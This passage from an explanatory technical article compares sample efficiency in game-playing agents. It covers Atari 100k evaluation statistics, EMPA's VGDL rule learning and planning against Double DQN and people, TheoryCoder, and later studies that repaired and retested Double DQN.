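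Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, and the interquartile mean averages about 65 in the middle. To show the uncertainty, they use a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, they draw five scores at random from the five runs, allowing repeats, and then compute the interquartile mean of all the draws. They do this thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

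Newer papers have largely adopted these tools. *From Observations to Events* (2026) also reports the probability that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen game, and performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score. But neither helps if the baseline is badly chosen.

### Rankings that change with the amount of play

SimPLe's first comparison assumed that Rainbow, the best trial-and-error learner at 200 million frames, would also be a strong opponent at 400,000. Korkmaz tested this assumption by training seven members of the DQN family on Atari 100k:

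| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% |
| Dueling network | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% |

C51, QR-DQN and IQN, which all predict a distribution of returns, do best with 200 million frames. After two hours of play, the much simpler dueling network has more than twice the median score of any of them.

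Korkmaz explains the reversal with a bound on *regret*, the total reward that a learner loses compared with perfect play. Suppose the learner describes each situation with *d* features and plays *K* episodes, and *I* measures how badly those features can represent the values it needs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret for each step of an episode is about

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K$$

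The first term is the loss from having to learn many features, and the second is the loss from having features that are too crude. For example, over 10,000 episodes, a small learner with 10 features and an error of 0.1 loses about 4,200, while a large one with 100 features and an error of 0.001 loses about 10,100. Over a million episodes, the small learner loses about 326,000 and the large one about 110,000.

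This proves that such reversals can happen for linear learners, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks. On Atari, Double DQN and C51 both have a higher mean than the dueling network, so its lead depends on using the median. Korkmaz also gave all seven agents the settings of DrQ, which is built on the dueling network, so the settings may have favoured that network.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of trial-and-error learner, though. With the same two hours of play, the median is 4.8% for DQN, 9.2% for Double DQN and 92% for BBF, so a world model with a median of 50% would score far above the first two but well below BBF.

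## Ninety unfamiliar games: EMPA, Double DQN and people

On Atari, the best neural world models are only slightly ahead of the best trial-and-error learners. The gap was far wider in a 2021 experiment by Tsividis and colleagues. Their agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), learns a game as a list of objects and rules. They compared it with 300 people, Double DQN and Rainbow on 90 games. EMPA learned about as efficiently as the people did, while Double DQN was more than a thousand times less efficient on half of the games.

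Tsividis and colleagues call their approach *theory-based reinforcement learning*. The agent infers an explicit theory of a game's objects and rules, then plans with it. The word "theory" comes from developmental psychology, where many researchers think that young children understand the world through intuitive theories of objects, physics, agents and goals.

### A game written as rules

EMPA represents its theories in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a compact notation for simple two-dimensional games. According to *General Video Game AI* (2018), the idea for VGDL came from researchers who wanted a competition for programs that can play many different video games. Tom Schaul released the first VGDL engine in 2013. His paper *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning* defines a game by the locations and movements of simple building blocks and the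 effects of their collisions.

The short game below adapts the maze in *Game Generation via Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhao and Liu, 2024):

```
SpriteSet
    wall   > Immovable
    spike  > Immovable
    exit   > Immovable
    avatar > MovingAvatar
InteractionSet
    avatar wall  > stepBack
    avatar spike > killSprite
    exit avatar  > killSprite
TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=exit   limit=0 win=True
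    SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
LevelMapping
    W > wall
    S > spike
    E > exit
    A > avatar
```

A level is a small picture drawn with the four letters at the end:

```
WWWWWWWW
WA  S  W
W     EW
WWWWWWWW
```

The first block lists the types of object and how each one moves. Walls, spikes and the exit stay where they are, and the player steers the avatar. The second block gives the result of each kind of contact. An avatar that runs into a wall steps back, and one that touches a spike disappears. The `killSprite` rule removes whichever object comes first in the line, so the exit vanishes when the avatar reaches it. Under the third block, the player wins when no exits are left and loses when no avatar is left.

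The order of the words in a rule matters. If the last contact rule read "avatar exit" instead of "exit avatar", the avatar would vanish at the exit and nobody could win. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually made this mistake when asked to write a maze game.

Rules can also depend on what the avatar has collected. In *Frogs*, a version of *Frogger*, the player crosses a river on floating logs. Touching a log adds to a counter called "safety", touching water subtracts from it, and water kills the avatar if the counter is too low.

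The rules of a game stay the same from level to level, and only the picture changes, so an agent that knows the rules can plan for a new level without practice.

### Scoring candidate rule sets

EMPA receives a symbolic description of the game instead of the screen image. This input gives the objects, their types, their positions and the events that occur when they touch. EMPA must find the VGDL description that best explains these observations. For a game with ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible VGDL descriptions.

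EMPA compares them with Bayes' rule. If θ is a candidate description (not the weights of a network, as in the formulas for DQN), *s* the sequence of game states and *a* the actions taken, then

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\; p(\theta)$$

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the description before any play. EMPA gives every description the same prior, so the ranking depends only on how well each one predicts the observed states. At each time step, EMPA multiplies the probabilities of the prediction's three parts.

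The simplest part concerns whether the game is won, lost or continuing. If a description implies the wrong outcome, its probability drops to zero.

For contacts, a description gets a probability just below 1 if the events it predicted are exactly those that occurred, and close to 0 otherwise. EMPA assumes that the same kind of contact always has the same result, so a single collision is almost enough to determine a rule.

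Objects that move freely take more watching. Suppose a red block moves one square to the right on each of four steps. A description that makes it a missile flying right predicts every move with probability 1. A description that makes it a random wanderer, which stays put or moves one square in any of four directions, predicts each move with probability 1/5, and all four with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{625}$$

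If these were the only two candidates, four steps of watching would make the missile 99.8% likely.

EMPA doesn't have to list all 10³⁷ descriptions, because it can score the movements, contacts and endings separately. It keeps a full set of probabilities for how each type of object moves, but only the single best rule for each kind of contact. When an event contradicts a contact rule, EMPA adds a condition to the rule instead of discarding it. For example, if a door blocks the avatar at first and later lets it win, EMPA proposes that the outcome depends on something the avatar is carrying, such as a key.

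EMPA assumes that a game ends only when the number of objects of some type reaches zero. This holds for most of the games, but some, such as *Jaws*, can also be won by surviving for 500 steps. EMPA cannot represent that rule, although an agent that avoids deadly objects will often win this way anyway.

### Looking for contacts it has not seen

EMPA doesn't need to act to learn how objects move, so it stands still and observes for the first 15 steps of a new game. The effects of contact are harder to learn, because often nothing happens until the avatar touches something.

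Ideally, an agent would choose the actions from which it expects to learn most about the rules, but working these out takes a lot of computation. EMPA can use a simpler method because it assumes that contact between the same two types always has the same result. It learns nearly everything about a pair from one contact, so the most informative events are contacts between types it has not yet seen touch. EMPA makes each of these contacts a goal, and its planner looks for a way to reach it. With ten types there are only 45 pairs, nine of which involve the avatar.

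EMPA extends this list of goals with two more rules. When the avatar's possessions change, EMPA marks all of the avatar's contacts as unknown again, since a key might open a door or even protect the avatar from an enemy. And when EMPA finds that it can remove objects of some type, it tries to remove all of them, in case that ends the game.

Tsividis and colleagues trace this process in *Zelda*, where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spiders. EMPA first watches the spiders until it can predict their movements. After several dozen steps, it has learned that walls block the way and spiders kill. After a few hundred steps, it has picked up the key and set out to touch everything again. About a hundred steps later, it has found that the key's only effect is that touching the door now wins the level. On the next level, it immediately plans a path to the key and then the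 door.

Epsilon-greedy exploration would need a lucky series of random moves to get from the key to the door. EMPA heads for both because it has not touched them before, even though neither has given it a reward.

### Planning with the learned rules

To plan, EMPA runs its most probable description as a simulator and searches through imagined futures. It keeps a list of imagined states, picks the most promising one, tries every action from there, adds the results to the list and repeats. The score that decides which state is most promising has three terms:

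$$V = R_{\text{goal}} + R_{\text{subgoal}} + R_{\text{gradient}}$$

The goal term is effectively infinity for a win, minus infinity for a loss, and zero otherwise. On its own, it would give no guidance until the search happened to reach an ending. The subgoal term therefore rewards partial progress, and the gradient term rewards getting closer to the next piece of progress.

Suppose that the player wins by collecting every diamond, that *n* diamonds remain and that the nearest is *d* squares away. Ignoring any dangers, the last two terms of the formula come to

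$$\frac{100}{n} - \frac{d}{n^2}$$

With five diamonds left and the nearest ten squares away, the score is 20 − 0.4 = 19.6. Moving one step closer raises it to 19.64. Picking up the diamond raises it to 25 − 0.625 ≈ 24.4 if the next one is also ten squares away. The search therefore gains a little from each step toward a diamond and much more from completing each part of the task. For ways of losing, the signs are reversed, so the score rises as the avatar moves away from things that can kill it.

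Even so, the number of imagined states would soon grow very large, so EMPA discards any state in which every object is in a position it has already occupied during the same search. For long plans, it starts with a limit of 1,000 imagined states and doubles the limit after repeated failures. When the game is changing fast, it searches for shorter plans, and if it finds none, it looks for a few safe moves.

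While it carries out a plan, EMPA compares each new state with its prediction. It plans again if the avatar is not where predicted, or if a dangerous object within three squares has moved unexpectedly. Tsividis and colleagues let EMPA compute for as long as it needed before each move, within its search limits and a total of 24 hours per game. EMPA is therefore efficient in game steps, but its computing time can be long.

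### The games and the players

The 90 games come from 27 originals. Tsividis and colleagues took 17 of these from the General Video Game AI competition and designed the other ten themselves, "with particular learning challenges in mind". They made one to four variants of each by changing its objects, their behaviour or the way to win. In one variant of *Aliens*, a game based on *Space Invaders*, the player wins by destroying the base that normally protects them. Each game has four to six levels, with the same rules but different layouts.

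Each of the 300 people played six games, so each game had 20 players, and nobody played two variants of the same original. They knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar, that each game had several levels, and that they should figure out how it worked. Every object was a plain coloured square, and the colours differed from player to player, so players could not rely on associations such as red meaning danger.

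The agents also played with plain coloured squares. EMPA played each game ten times. Double DQN and Rainbow played each game three times, for up to 1 million steps per run.

Games ran continuously for people but waited for each move by an agent, so Tsividis and colleagues count the player's actions instead of the game's time steps. This favors people in one way, because an agent uses up a step when it waits, while a person can watch without pressing a key. But people also had to react in real time, whereas EMPA could take hours.

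### Measuring learning efficiency

Counting steps alone would flatter an agent that wins one easy level quickly and then gets stuck. Tsividis and colleagues therefore combine progress with speed. If a player wins *w* of a game's *L* levels in *n* steps, its learning efficiency is

$$\kappa = \frac{w}{L} \times \frac{w}{n}$$

In the puzzle game *Bait*, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, then take the key to a door. EMPA solved all five levels in just under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Taking 1,000 steps as a round figure, its efficiency is

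$$\kappa_{\text{EMPA}} = \frac{5}{5} \times \frac{5}{1{,}000} = 0.005$$

Double DQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two and never solved a third:

$$\kappa_{\text{Double DQN}} = \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{2}{250{,}000} = 0.0000032$$

The ratio is about 1,560. A factor of 250 comes from the step counts. The other factor, 6.25, comes from completing 2.5 times as many levels, because the formula squares the number of levels completed.

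This measure depends on when we stop counting steps for an agent that never finishes. The calculation above stops at the second win. Counting all million steps would give a ratio of 6,250. A figure such as "1,000 times less efficient" is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

Results on three other games show how much the gap varies:

| Game | EMPA | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| *Butterflies* | Five levels within 1,000 steps | Four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, never the fifth |
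| *Zelda* | All levels within 500 steps | Four levels in 100,000 steps, never the fifth |
| *Zelda* with three keys | All levels within 2,000 steps | 800,000 steps to reach the third level, never further |

The same calculation for *Butterflies*, where the player catches insects that move at random, gives a ratio of only about 31. Random moves make progress there because the avatar can bump into a butterfly by accident. Double DQN still failed on the last level, where a small change in the shape of the obstacles made its learned strategy ineffective. In *Zelda* with three keys, a player moving at random must touch all three keys and then the door to win.

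### Results on the 90 games

EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games. It was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games and less efficient on about a third. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45, and more than 10,000 times on 22. On several games, Double DQN never won a level.

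Rainbow did no better on average, although it learns much faster than Double DQN on Atari. Tsividis and colleagues attribute this partly to the random phase at the start of training, which outlasts the 1,000 actions or so that people generally need. The best of the three exploration schedules they tried for Double DQN lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over 100,000 steps, so after 1,000 steps epsilon was still

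$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.991$$

Rainbow does not start training until it has stored 20,000 steps. Both agents had little chance to learn in the time people took to finish. But this does not explain the whole gap. On *Bait*, Double DQN played another 900,000 steps after the random phase ended and still won only two levels.

The range that counts as matching people is wide enough to include agents that learn ten times faster or ten times slower than people. On one game, none of EMPA's ten runs got past the first level, and on *Sokoban* and one variant of *Boulderdash*, fewer than three of the ten runs had an efficiency above zero.

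EMPA differs from people in some systematic ways. It moves faster than most people can, and it always considers every available action, whereas people sometimes overlook a useful one. However, it does not assume that a game has only one way to win, so it may keep searching for others after finding the first. These differences partly cancel out, so similar overall efficiency does not prove that EMPA and people learn in the same way.

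A later test by Botos and colleagues was less favourable to EMPA. It used nine-level versions of seven of these games, in which later levels add new rules. EMPA solved 64% of the levels and people solved 75%. On *Bait*, EMPA solved only 6% and people solved 78%. EMPA's strong 2021 result on that game may therefore depend on the particular levels or on how many steps it could use.

### Contacts with deadly objects

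Tsividis and colleagues also recorded which objects each player touched, to see how it learned as well as how efficiently. They sorted the objects in 78 games into four groups: those that help the player win or score, those needed along the way (such as keys), harmful ones and neutral ones. Double DQN mostly touched neutral objects, mainly walls, because walls are everywhere and random moves run into them. People and EMPA went straight to objects they had not yet touched, then returned mainly to the useful ones.

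The difference was largest for objects that immediately end the game. People and EMPA touched these only a few times in all their play, while Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

EMPA needs so few deaths because it stores the danger as a rule about a type of object. After one fatal contact with a spider, it can predict that touching any other spider will be fatal, in any position and on any level. Double DQN has to lower the Q-value of moving into a spider on every screen where one is close. Some of what it learns on one screen carries over to similar screens, but the network has no separate entry for "spider" to change.

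These counts are totals, and Double DQN played up to a thousand times as long as people. A thousand fatal contacts in a million steps is one in every 1,000 steps, a lower rate than five in a 1,000-step game. The counts therefore show how many mistakes Double DQN made before it learned, not that it made fatal contacts at a higher rate. That total would matter a great deal where each mistake does serious harm.

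### Removing parts of EMPA

Comparing EMPA with reduced versions of itself gives a better idea of which of its parts matter than comparing it with Double DQN. Tsividis and colleagues tested two sets of reduced versions and ran each version five times.

In the first set, epsilon-greedy exploration replaced the goals of touching new objects, so the agent planned only for wins and otherwise moved at random. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 or 2,000 steps, a much shorter random phase than Double DQN's. These versions failed on many games, about as often as Double DQN. In a game such as *Zelda*, an agent cannot learn that carrying the key to the door wins until it happens to do so, so its planner has no goal before then.

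The second set of variants kept EMPA's exploration but weakened its planner. Each variant lacked the subgoals, the distance term, both of these, the discarding of repeated states, or all three aids. Every variant failed to solve even one level of some games, and those lacking several aids did worse. The weakened planners often failed on the same kind of game where random exploration had failed, because a search through imagined moves also has trouble finding a long sequence that is rewarded only at the end.

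These tests are good evidence that a learned model of the rules is not enough. The reduced agents kept EMPA's rule language and its way of scoring descriptions, but many still failed about as often as an agent with no model. Much of EMPA's advantage must come from how it uses its rules to choose what to try and where to go.

The tests do not show how much the rules themselves contribute. Measuring that would require the opposite experiment, either giving a trial-and-error learner EMPA's exploration goals or replacing the VGDL rules with a neural world model. The object types would also help a trial-and-error learner, since an agent must be able to tell types apart to set out to touch every new one.

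### Was the comparison fair?

EMPA received a list of objects and their types, while Double DQN received a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. Because these games use plain coloured squares, perception was a smaller obstacle than on Atari, but the network still had to learn that colour marks an object's type and that position matters. Tsividis and colleagues did not test Double DQN with EMPA's input.

EMPA also started with information about which object was its avatar, what kind of avatar it was, what it could shoot and which objects were walls. It had to learn that walls block movement. Tsividis and colleagues argue that EMPA could also have learned the information it was given, with more computing. That is plausible for walls, which are numerous and never move. To identify its avatar, an agent would have to press a few keys and see which object responds, which would add only a few steps.

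EMPA's rule language gave it a much bigger advantage. All 90 games are VGDL programs, and EMPA searches among VGDL programs, so an exact or nearly exact description of a game is almost always one of its candidates. It considers only 14 kinds of contact result, such as pushing, destroying, picking up and teleporting, so learning a game is roughly a matter of choosing among them for each pair of object types. When EMPA plans, it runs its theory on the same engine as the games. Botos and colleagues describe this as having "the ground-truth VGDL ontology and simulator". Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its language less closely.

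Double DQN may also have been weaker than necessary. Apart from the three exploration schedules, Tsividis and colleagues report a single set of settings for all 90 games, with a replay memory of 50,000 transitions instead of DQN's million. Their Rainbow used settings that Kaiser and colleagues had tuned for Atari, although other researchers had already found better ones for short periods of play. Botos and colleagues later found seven errors in the code of a related Double DQN from 2023, but this does not show that the 2021 version had them.

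A better-tuned learner would probably narrow the gap, but a factor of 1,000 is a lot to make up. On *Bait*, Double DQN would have had to finish all five levels within about 10,000 steps to come within a factor of ten of EMPA, and its random phase alone lasted about 100,000.

Tsividis and colleagues aimed to model learners who arrive with expectations about objects, contacts and goals, so building in those expectations was the point of the experiment. They did not intend either Double DQN or Rainbow as a baseline for EMPA. The comparison is reasonable for their purpose, and gives a rough idea of how much built-in knowledge, purposeful exploration and planning together help on games that suit them. It does not test whether a structured model learns better than trial and error when both start with the same information.

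### From VGDL to Python

EMPA's language limits it to games in which everything happens through contact between two objects. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, replaced that language with Python, a general programming language. Their agent, TheoryCoder, takes up to ten random actions and then asks the language model GPT-4o to write a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. If a plan fails, TheoryCoder sends GPT-4o the predicted and actual outcomes and asks for a correction.

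The agent plans in two stages. A planner first finds a sequence of abstract steps, such as "push this box into a hole", and a second search finds the key presses for each step. On the first level of *Sokoban*, this took about 25 seconds, while a search without the abstract steps had found nothing after 500 seconds. With one request to GPT-4o per game, TheoryCoder solved every level of *Sokoban* and a variant of *Push Boulders*, two games on which EMPA had done badly. It also solved 13 levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. A rule such as "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag, which VGDL's contact rules cannot express.

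TheoryCoder still needed a lot of human help, because Ahmed and colleagues wrote the abstract steps for each game by hand. For *Sokoban* they included a check that no box was stuck in a corner, which is much of what a beginner has to learn about the game.

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) removed most of this work in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*. In their agent, TheoryCoder-2, the language model writes the abstract steps itself after seeing a few toy examples such as "eat", and the agent keeps these steps for later games. It learned a "move onto" step in a simple labyrinth and reused it in a maze and in *Sokoban*. Over 13 tasks it used about 122,000 tokens (pieces of text that a language model reads or writes), compared with 438,000 for WorldCoder, an earlier agent that also writes its world model in Python but plans on only one level.

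Both agents still need a text description of the objects in the game, and the wording of that description can affect how well TheoryCoder-2 works. The model wrote faulty code when the description listed "open door" and "closed door" as separate objects. It worked reliably only after the researchers described a door as one object that could be open or closed.

Neither paper includes Double DQN, and both measure efficiency in requests or tokens instead of game steps, so their results cannot be compared directly with EMPA's. The built-in knowledge also comes from a different source. EMPA's designers chose its vocabulary, and anyone can read the list, whereas GPT-4o learned from a vast amount of text that almost certainly included the rules of *Sokoban*. It is therefore hard to tell how much of that game TheoryCoder learned by playing.

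## Two later tests of Double DQN: ten lives per game, and a repaired and tuned version

Two later studies tested Double DQN on VGDL games. In one, each player had about ten lives to learn a game, and Double DQN won no levels. In the other, researchers corrected seven errors in an earlier Double DQN's code and tuned it separately for each game. The repaired agent still learned much more slowly than people, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used.

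### Twenty candidate sets of rules

Cédric Colas and his colleagues ran the ten-lives test in *Language and Experience*, using ten games of four levels each. Their agent is a descendant of EMPA that also learns a game as a VGDL program and plans with it. EMPA keeps only the best rule for each kind of contact, while the new agent keeps 20 complete candidate programs and can tell what it is unsure about from where they disagree.

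The agent weighs the candidates with a prior that favours simple games. Any two types of object have a 25% chance of affecting each other, and if they do, each of nine effects is equally likely. A particular rule, such as "yellow kills the avatar", therefore has a prior probability of 0.25/9, compared with 0.75 for no effect:

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25 / 9} = 27$$

A program with this rule starts out 27 times less likely than the same program without it. To overtake the simpler one, it has to explain the agent's experience more than 27 times as well.

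Each program also runs as a playable game, so the agent has a simple way to check it. The agent sets the simulated game to a state it has just been in and repeats the action it took there, 20 times. If a yellow square moved left in the real game and does so in five of the 20 simulations, the program gives that event a probability of 25%. The agent multiplies these probabilities over all the events it has seen.

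Once per second of game time, the agent copies the more likely programs, drops the less likely ones, and tries changing single rules in those that remain. It always accepts a change that makes a program more probable. If a change makes a program a third as probable, the agent accepts it a third of the time, which helps it avoid settling too early on a wrong set of rules. After a death, or when a new kind of object appears, it does 20 rounds of revision at once.

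The agent chooses its next goal by scoring each contact it could cause. A contact that helps to win is worth 10 points, one that creates a useful tool 6, and one that only collects something 2. The agent then adds a measure of disagreement among its 20 programs. If 12 predict that yellow kills the avatar, five that it blocks the way, and three that nothing happens, the disagreement is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. It can never exceed 0.95, so curiosity matters mainly when the agent sees no way yet to make progress. Once it has a goal, the agent uses its most probable program to search for a good sequence of ten actions, and runs a few three-step simulations to check for deaths it may have missed.

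### Three comparison agents

The researchers compared this agent with three others. One received the true rules and only had to plan. Another was a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, which read recent game states as text, kept notes of up to 400 words, and reasoned about them before choosing each action. The third, Double DQN, learned by trial and error without any structured knowledge. Forty people also learned the games from play alone, 20 on each game.

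| Player | Result within ten lives |
|---|---|
| Agent given the true rules | Solved most games in its first life |
| Agent with 20 candidate programs | Solved all ten games |
| Median person | Solved nine of the ten games |
| Bare language model | At most one level of any game, and none in seven games |
| Double DQN | No levels |

Comparing the full agent with one that has the true rules helps to separate learning from planning. The agent with the true rules usually needed one life, while the full agent needed a median of 2.5 attempts and people needed four. The full agent therefore needed only one or two extra lives to learn the rules.

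Different games were hard for people and for the full agent. *Relational* requires players to push objects together to make new ones. A quarter of the people tried the combinations systematically and did about as well as the agent, but 40% could not solve even two levels. In *Avoid George*, where the player protects others from a roaming enemy, the agent solved a median of all four levels, while people solved a median of none. To imitate human reaction times, the researchers limited their agents to about five moves per second of game time. But a full run took between an hour and a day on a powerful graphics processor, so the agent had far more time to choose its moves than a person does.

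In another part of the study, people and the full agent could read advice from an earlier player. For each candidate program, the agent used the language model to estimate how likely a player would be to write that message if the program were true. For example, "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely if yellow kills. Advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. But one person and one agent avoided harmless green blocks for the first three lives after reading that they were dangerous. The study left out reinforcement learners that can use language because they need thousands of episodes to learn what the words mean.

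### What a score of zero shows

In *Language and Experience*, the instructions people read before playing give them 15 lives per game, but the results count progress within ten. The researchers probably stopped the comparison at the tenth life, although they do not say so. The difference hardly matters for Double DQN, which would have learned little more in five extra lives.

The paper does not list Double DQN's learning settings, so the number of updates it made has to be an estimate. The games run at 20 frames per second, and an agent acts about five times per second. Suppose each life lasts a full minute, which is generous for an agent that moves almost at random among deadly objects. Ten lives then give

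$$10 \times 60 \times 5 = 3{,}000 \text{ actions}$$

The number of updates depends on when learning starts and how often the network updates. Here is what 3,000 actions would allow under several settings that researchers have used on Atari:

| Settings | Actions before learning starts | Actions per update | Updates in ten lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN as Nagarajan and colleagues ran it | 50,000 | not needed | 0 |
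| Standard Rainbow | 20,000 | 4 | 0 |
| DQN's update rate with no waiting period | 0 | 4 | 750 |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 1,600 | 1 | 1,400 |

Even the last row is far below the 100,000 updates per level that Double DQN could make in the later study. Double DQN would also still be choosing 97% of its moves at random after 3,000 actions, on the exploration schedule that worked best for it in the 2021 EMPA experiment.

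The zero therefore follows almost entirely from arithmetic. It shows that an ordinary Double DQN cannot learn a game in ten lives, but not whether it would have succeeded after 50 lives or would never have succeeded.

In a longer run, Double DQN played each game for up to 2,000 episodes, 200 times the ten-life budget. It solved *Aliens* within 50 lives, because every alien it shoots earns a point and random shots hit some of them. It also solved *Bees and Birds*, *Jaws* and *Missile Command*, whose rewards are fairly direct too. It did not solve the other six games, and it never won a level of *Relational*, *Preconditions* or *Avoid George*.

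The structured agent usually mastered both *Aliens* and *Preconditions* within two lives. On *Aliens*, Double DQN needed at most about 25 times as many lives. On *Preconditions*, it had a thousand times as many and still made no progress. In that game, green objects kill a player who is not carrying a white object, and the player must get past them to reach the gold objects. An agent that tries moves at random will seldom pick up a white object, get past the green ones and reach the gold ones in that order.

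The slides for *Language and Experience* attribute the failure of deep reinforcement learning to low sample efficiency and "no exploration capabilities". The second reason is overstated, because Double DQN does explore, though without purpose. As in the 2021 comparison, the agents differ in both exploration and knowledge.

### Seven errors in an earlier Double DQN

The other study, by Botos and colleagues, reuses a brain-imaging experiment that Momchil Tomov and colleagues published in 2023. Thirty-two people learned VGDL games in an MRI scanner. Each person played six games with nine levels each, and spent one minute on each level whether or not they won it. Later levels add new rules. In *Bait*, for example, players first learn to fetch a key and later have to make one by pushing metal into a mould.

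Tomov and colleagues had compared people's brain activity with the internal states of EMPA and Double DQN. Tomov is also a senior author of the new study, which lists seven errors in the code of the 2023 Double DQN:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random exploration chose between only two of the six actions | The agent tried the other four only if its network rated one of them highest |
| The input was the difference between two successive screens | The network lost track of where objects were, and anything standing still disappeared |
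| Training cut all rewards to between −1 and 1 | Large and small rewards could look the same |
| Reloading a saved agent restored only the target network | The network that chose the actions went back to its untrained weights |
| A faulty condition controlled when to save the agent | Worse versions could overwrite better ones |
| Updates of the target network followed the total step count, not the count within an episode | Copies came at irregular intervals |
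| The code never set the random seed | Nobody could reproduce a run exactly |

The first two probably harmed learning the most. If both available actions were directions, an agent moving at random could travel only along one line or towards one corner. It would almost never fetch a key from one side of a level and carry it to a door on the other.

Two items on the list look more like design choices. DeepMind's own DQN clips rewards to between −1 and 1, and it counts steps across episodes to decide when to copy its target network. Clipping may still do more harm in games where a player can learn something about the rules from the sizes of rewards.

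The 2021 EMPA experiment may plausibly have used the same code as the 2023 study. Pedro Tsividis led the 2021 experiment and also worked on the 2023 study, and both versions of Double DQN took colour pictures scaled to a fixed size as input. But Botos and colleagues examined only the 2023 version, so they did not settle whether the code was shared.

One result from 2021 counts against the exploration error. Double DQN won the first level of *Bait* as fast as people did, while about 99% of its moves were random. That would be surprising if it could choose between only two actions, because the player must get a key and then reach a door. The result has no bearing on the other six errors. *Language and Experience* does not say which implementation of Double DQN it used, so that version may have had similar errors.

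### One channel per object type, and 256 settings per game

The 2023 agent received each level as a colour picture, stretched to the same size whatever the level's shape, so a square tile could become a tall rectangle in one level and a wide one in another. Botos and colleagues replaced the picture with a stack of grids, one for each type of object. If a level contains an avatar, walls, a key and a door, the network receives four grids, and the key's grid holds a 1 where there is a key and a 0 everywhere else.

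The new input removes one of Double DQN's handicaps in the 2021 experiment, because the network no longer has to learn that colour marks an object's type. It still has to learn from reward alone what each type does.

The researchers then tuned nine settings, including the learning rate, discount factor, replay memory size and length of the random phase, with 31,104 possible combinations. For each game, the search tried 256 combinations, stopped the weakest early, and kept the one with the highest average reward over the nine levels. The tuning used the same levels as the test, which helps Double DQN. Its step counts would be far higher if they included the play used in the search.

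The search did not include any short random phase, however. Its fastest option lowered epsilon to 0.01 over 100,000 steps, so after 1,500 steps epsilon would still be

$$1 - 0.99 \times \frac{1{,}500}{100{,}000} \approx 0.985$$

The typical person wins a new level within 46 to 124 steps, depending on the game. With any of the 31,104 combinations, Double DQN would have moved mostly at random for that long. Tuning could make it a better learner over tens of thousands of steps, but the study does not show how fast it could learn with exploration suited to short play. The researchers also do not give matching scores for the unrepaired agent, so the benefit of the repairs is unknown.

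EfficientZero V2, the agent that searches ahead with a learned neural model, received the same grids and an equally large search for settings. It also practised on three easier levels the researchers designed by hand for each game. The test also included EMPA and eight *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Five came from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek.

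The reasoning models read the colour and position of each object as text. They had a general description of grid games and some hints about discovering rules, but not the rules themselves. At each step they could reread their earlier observations and reasoning, and they had to win a level twice in a row before moving on.

### Results on the brain-imaging games

The distances below compare each player's steps to a first win with people's, on the logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match.

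| Player | Distance from people in steps to a first win | Levels solved | Median steps per later win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22, with its practice levels | Not reported on this basis | 40 |

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. A distance of 3.07 would mean a factor of about 21 with natural logarithms and more than 1,000 with base 10, so it is safer to use the numbers of steps. These are the medians for people and Double DQN on the six games for which the researchers list both:

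| Game | People | Double DQN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Helper* | 71 | 261 | 4 |
| *Lemmings* | 46 | 215 | 5 |
| *Avoid George* | 86 | 471 | 5 |
| *Chase* | 124 | 1,580 | 13 |
| *Bait* | 75 | 1,474 | 20 |
| *Zelda* | 62 | 23,940 | 386 |

Most of these ratios are far smaller than the thousandfold gaps of 2021, but the 2021 measure penalised an agent for every level it failed to win, while these medians leave unsolved levels out. Double DQN failed on most levels, so the ratios understate how far behind it was. On *Zelda*, the gap is large even with unsolved levels left out.

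The repairs, the tuning or the new input may still have helped. In *Language and Experience*, Double DQN won no levels of *Avoid George* in 2,000 episodes, while the tuned version won some levels of a game with the same name and a similar aim. This is only weak evidence, because the levels may have differed.

### Why one solve rate is 28% and another 47%

The main text of the study by Botos and colleagues gives Double DQN's solve rate as 28%, or 225 of the 792 levels in the sequences attempted. An appendix table gives an average of 47%. Averaging over games instead of levels cannot explain the difference, because the lowest rate for any game in the table is 35%, so any weighted average would be at least 35%.

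The researchers do not explain the mismatch, but the table probably counts only the levels that an agent reached. An agent that gets stuck on the third level would then have two successes out of three, not two out of nine. Other figures fit this reading:

- People moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, so they reached every level. Their two figures are nearly the same, at 75% and 76%.
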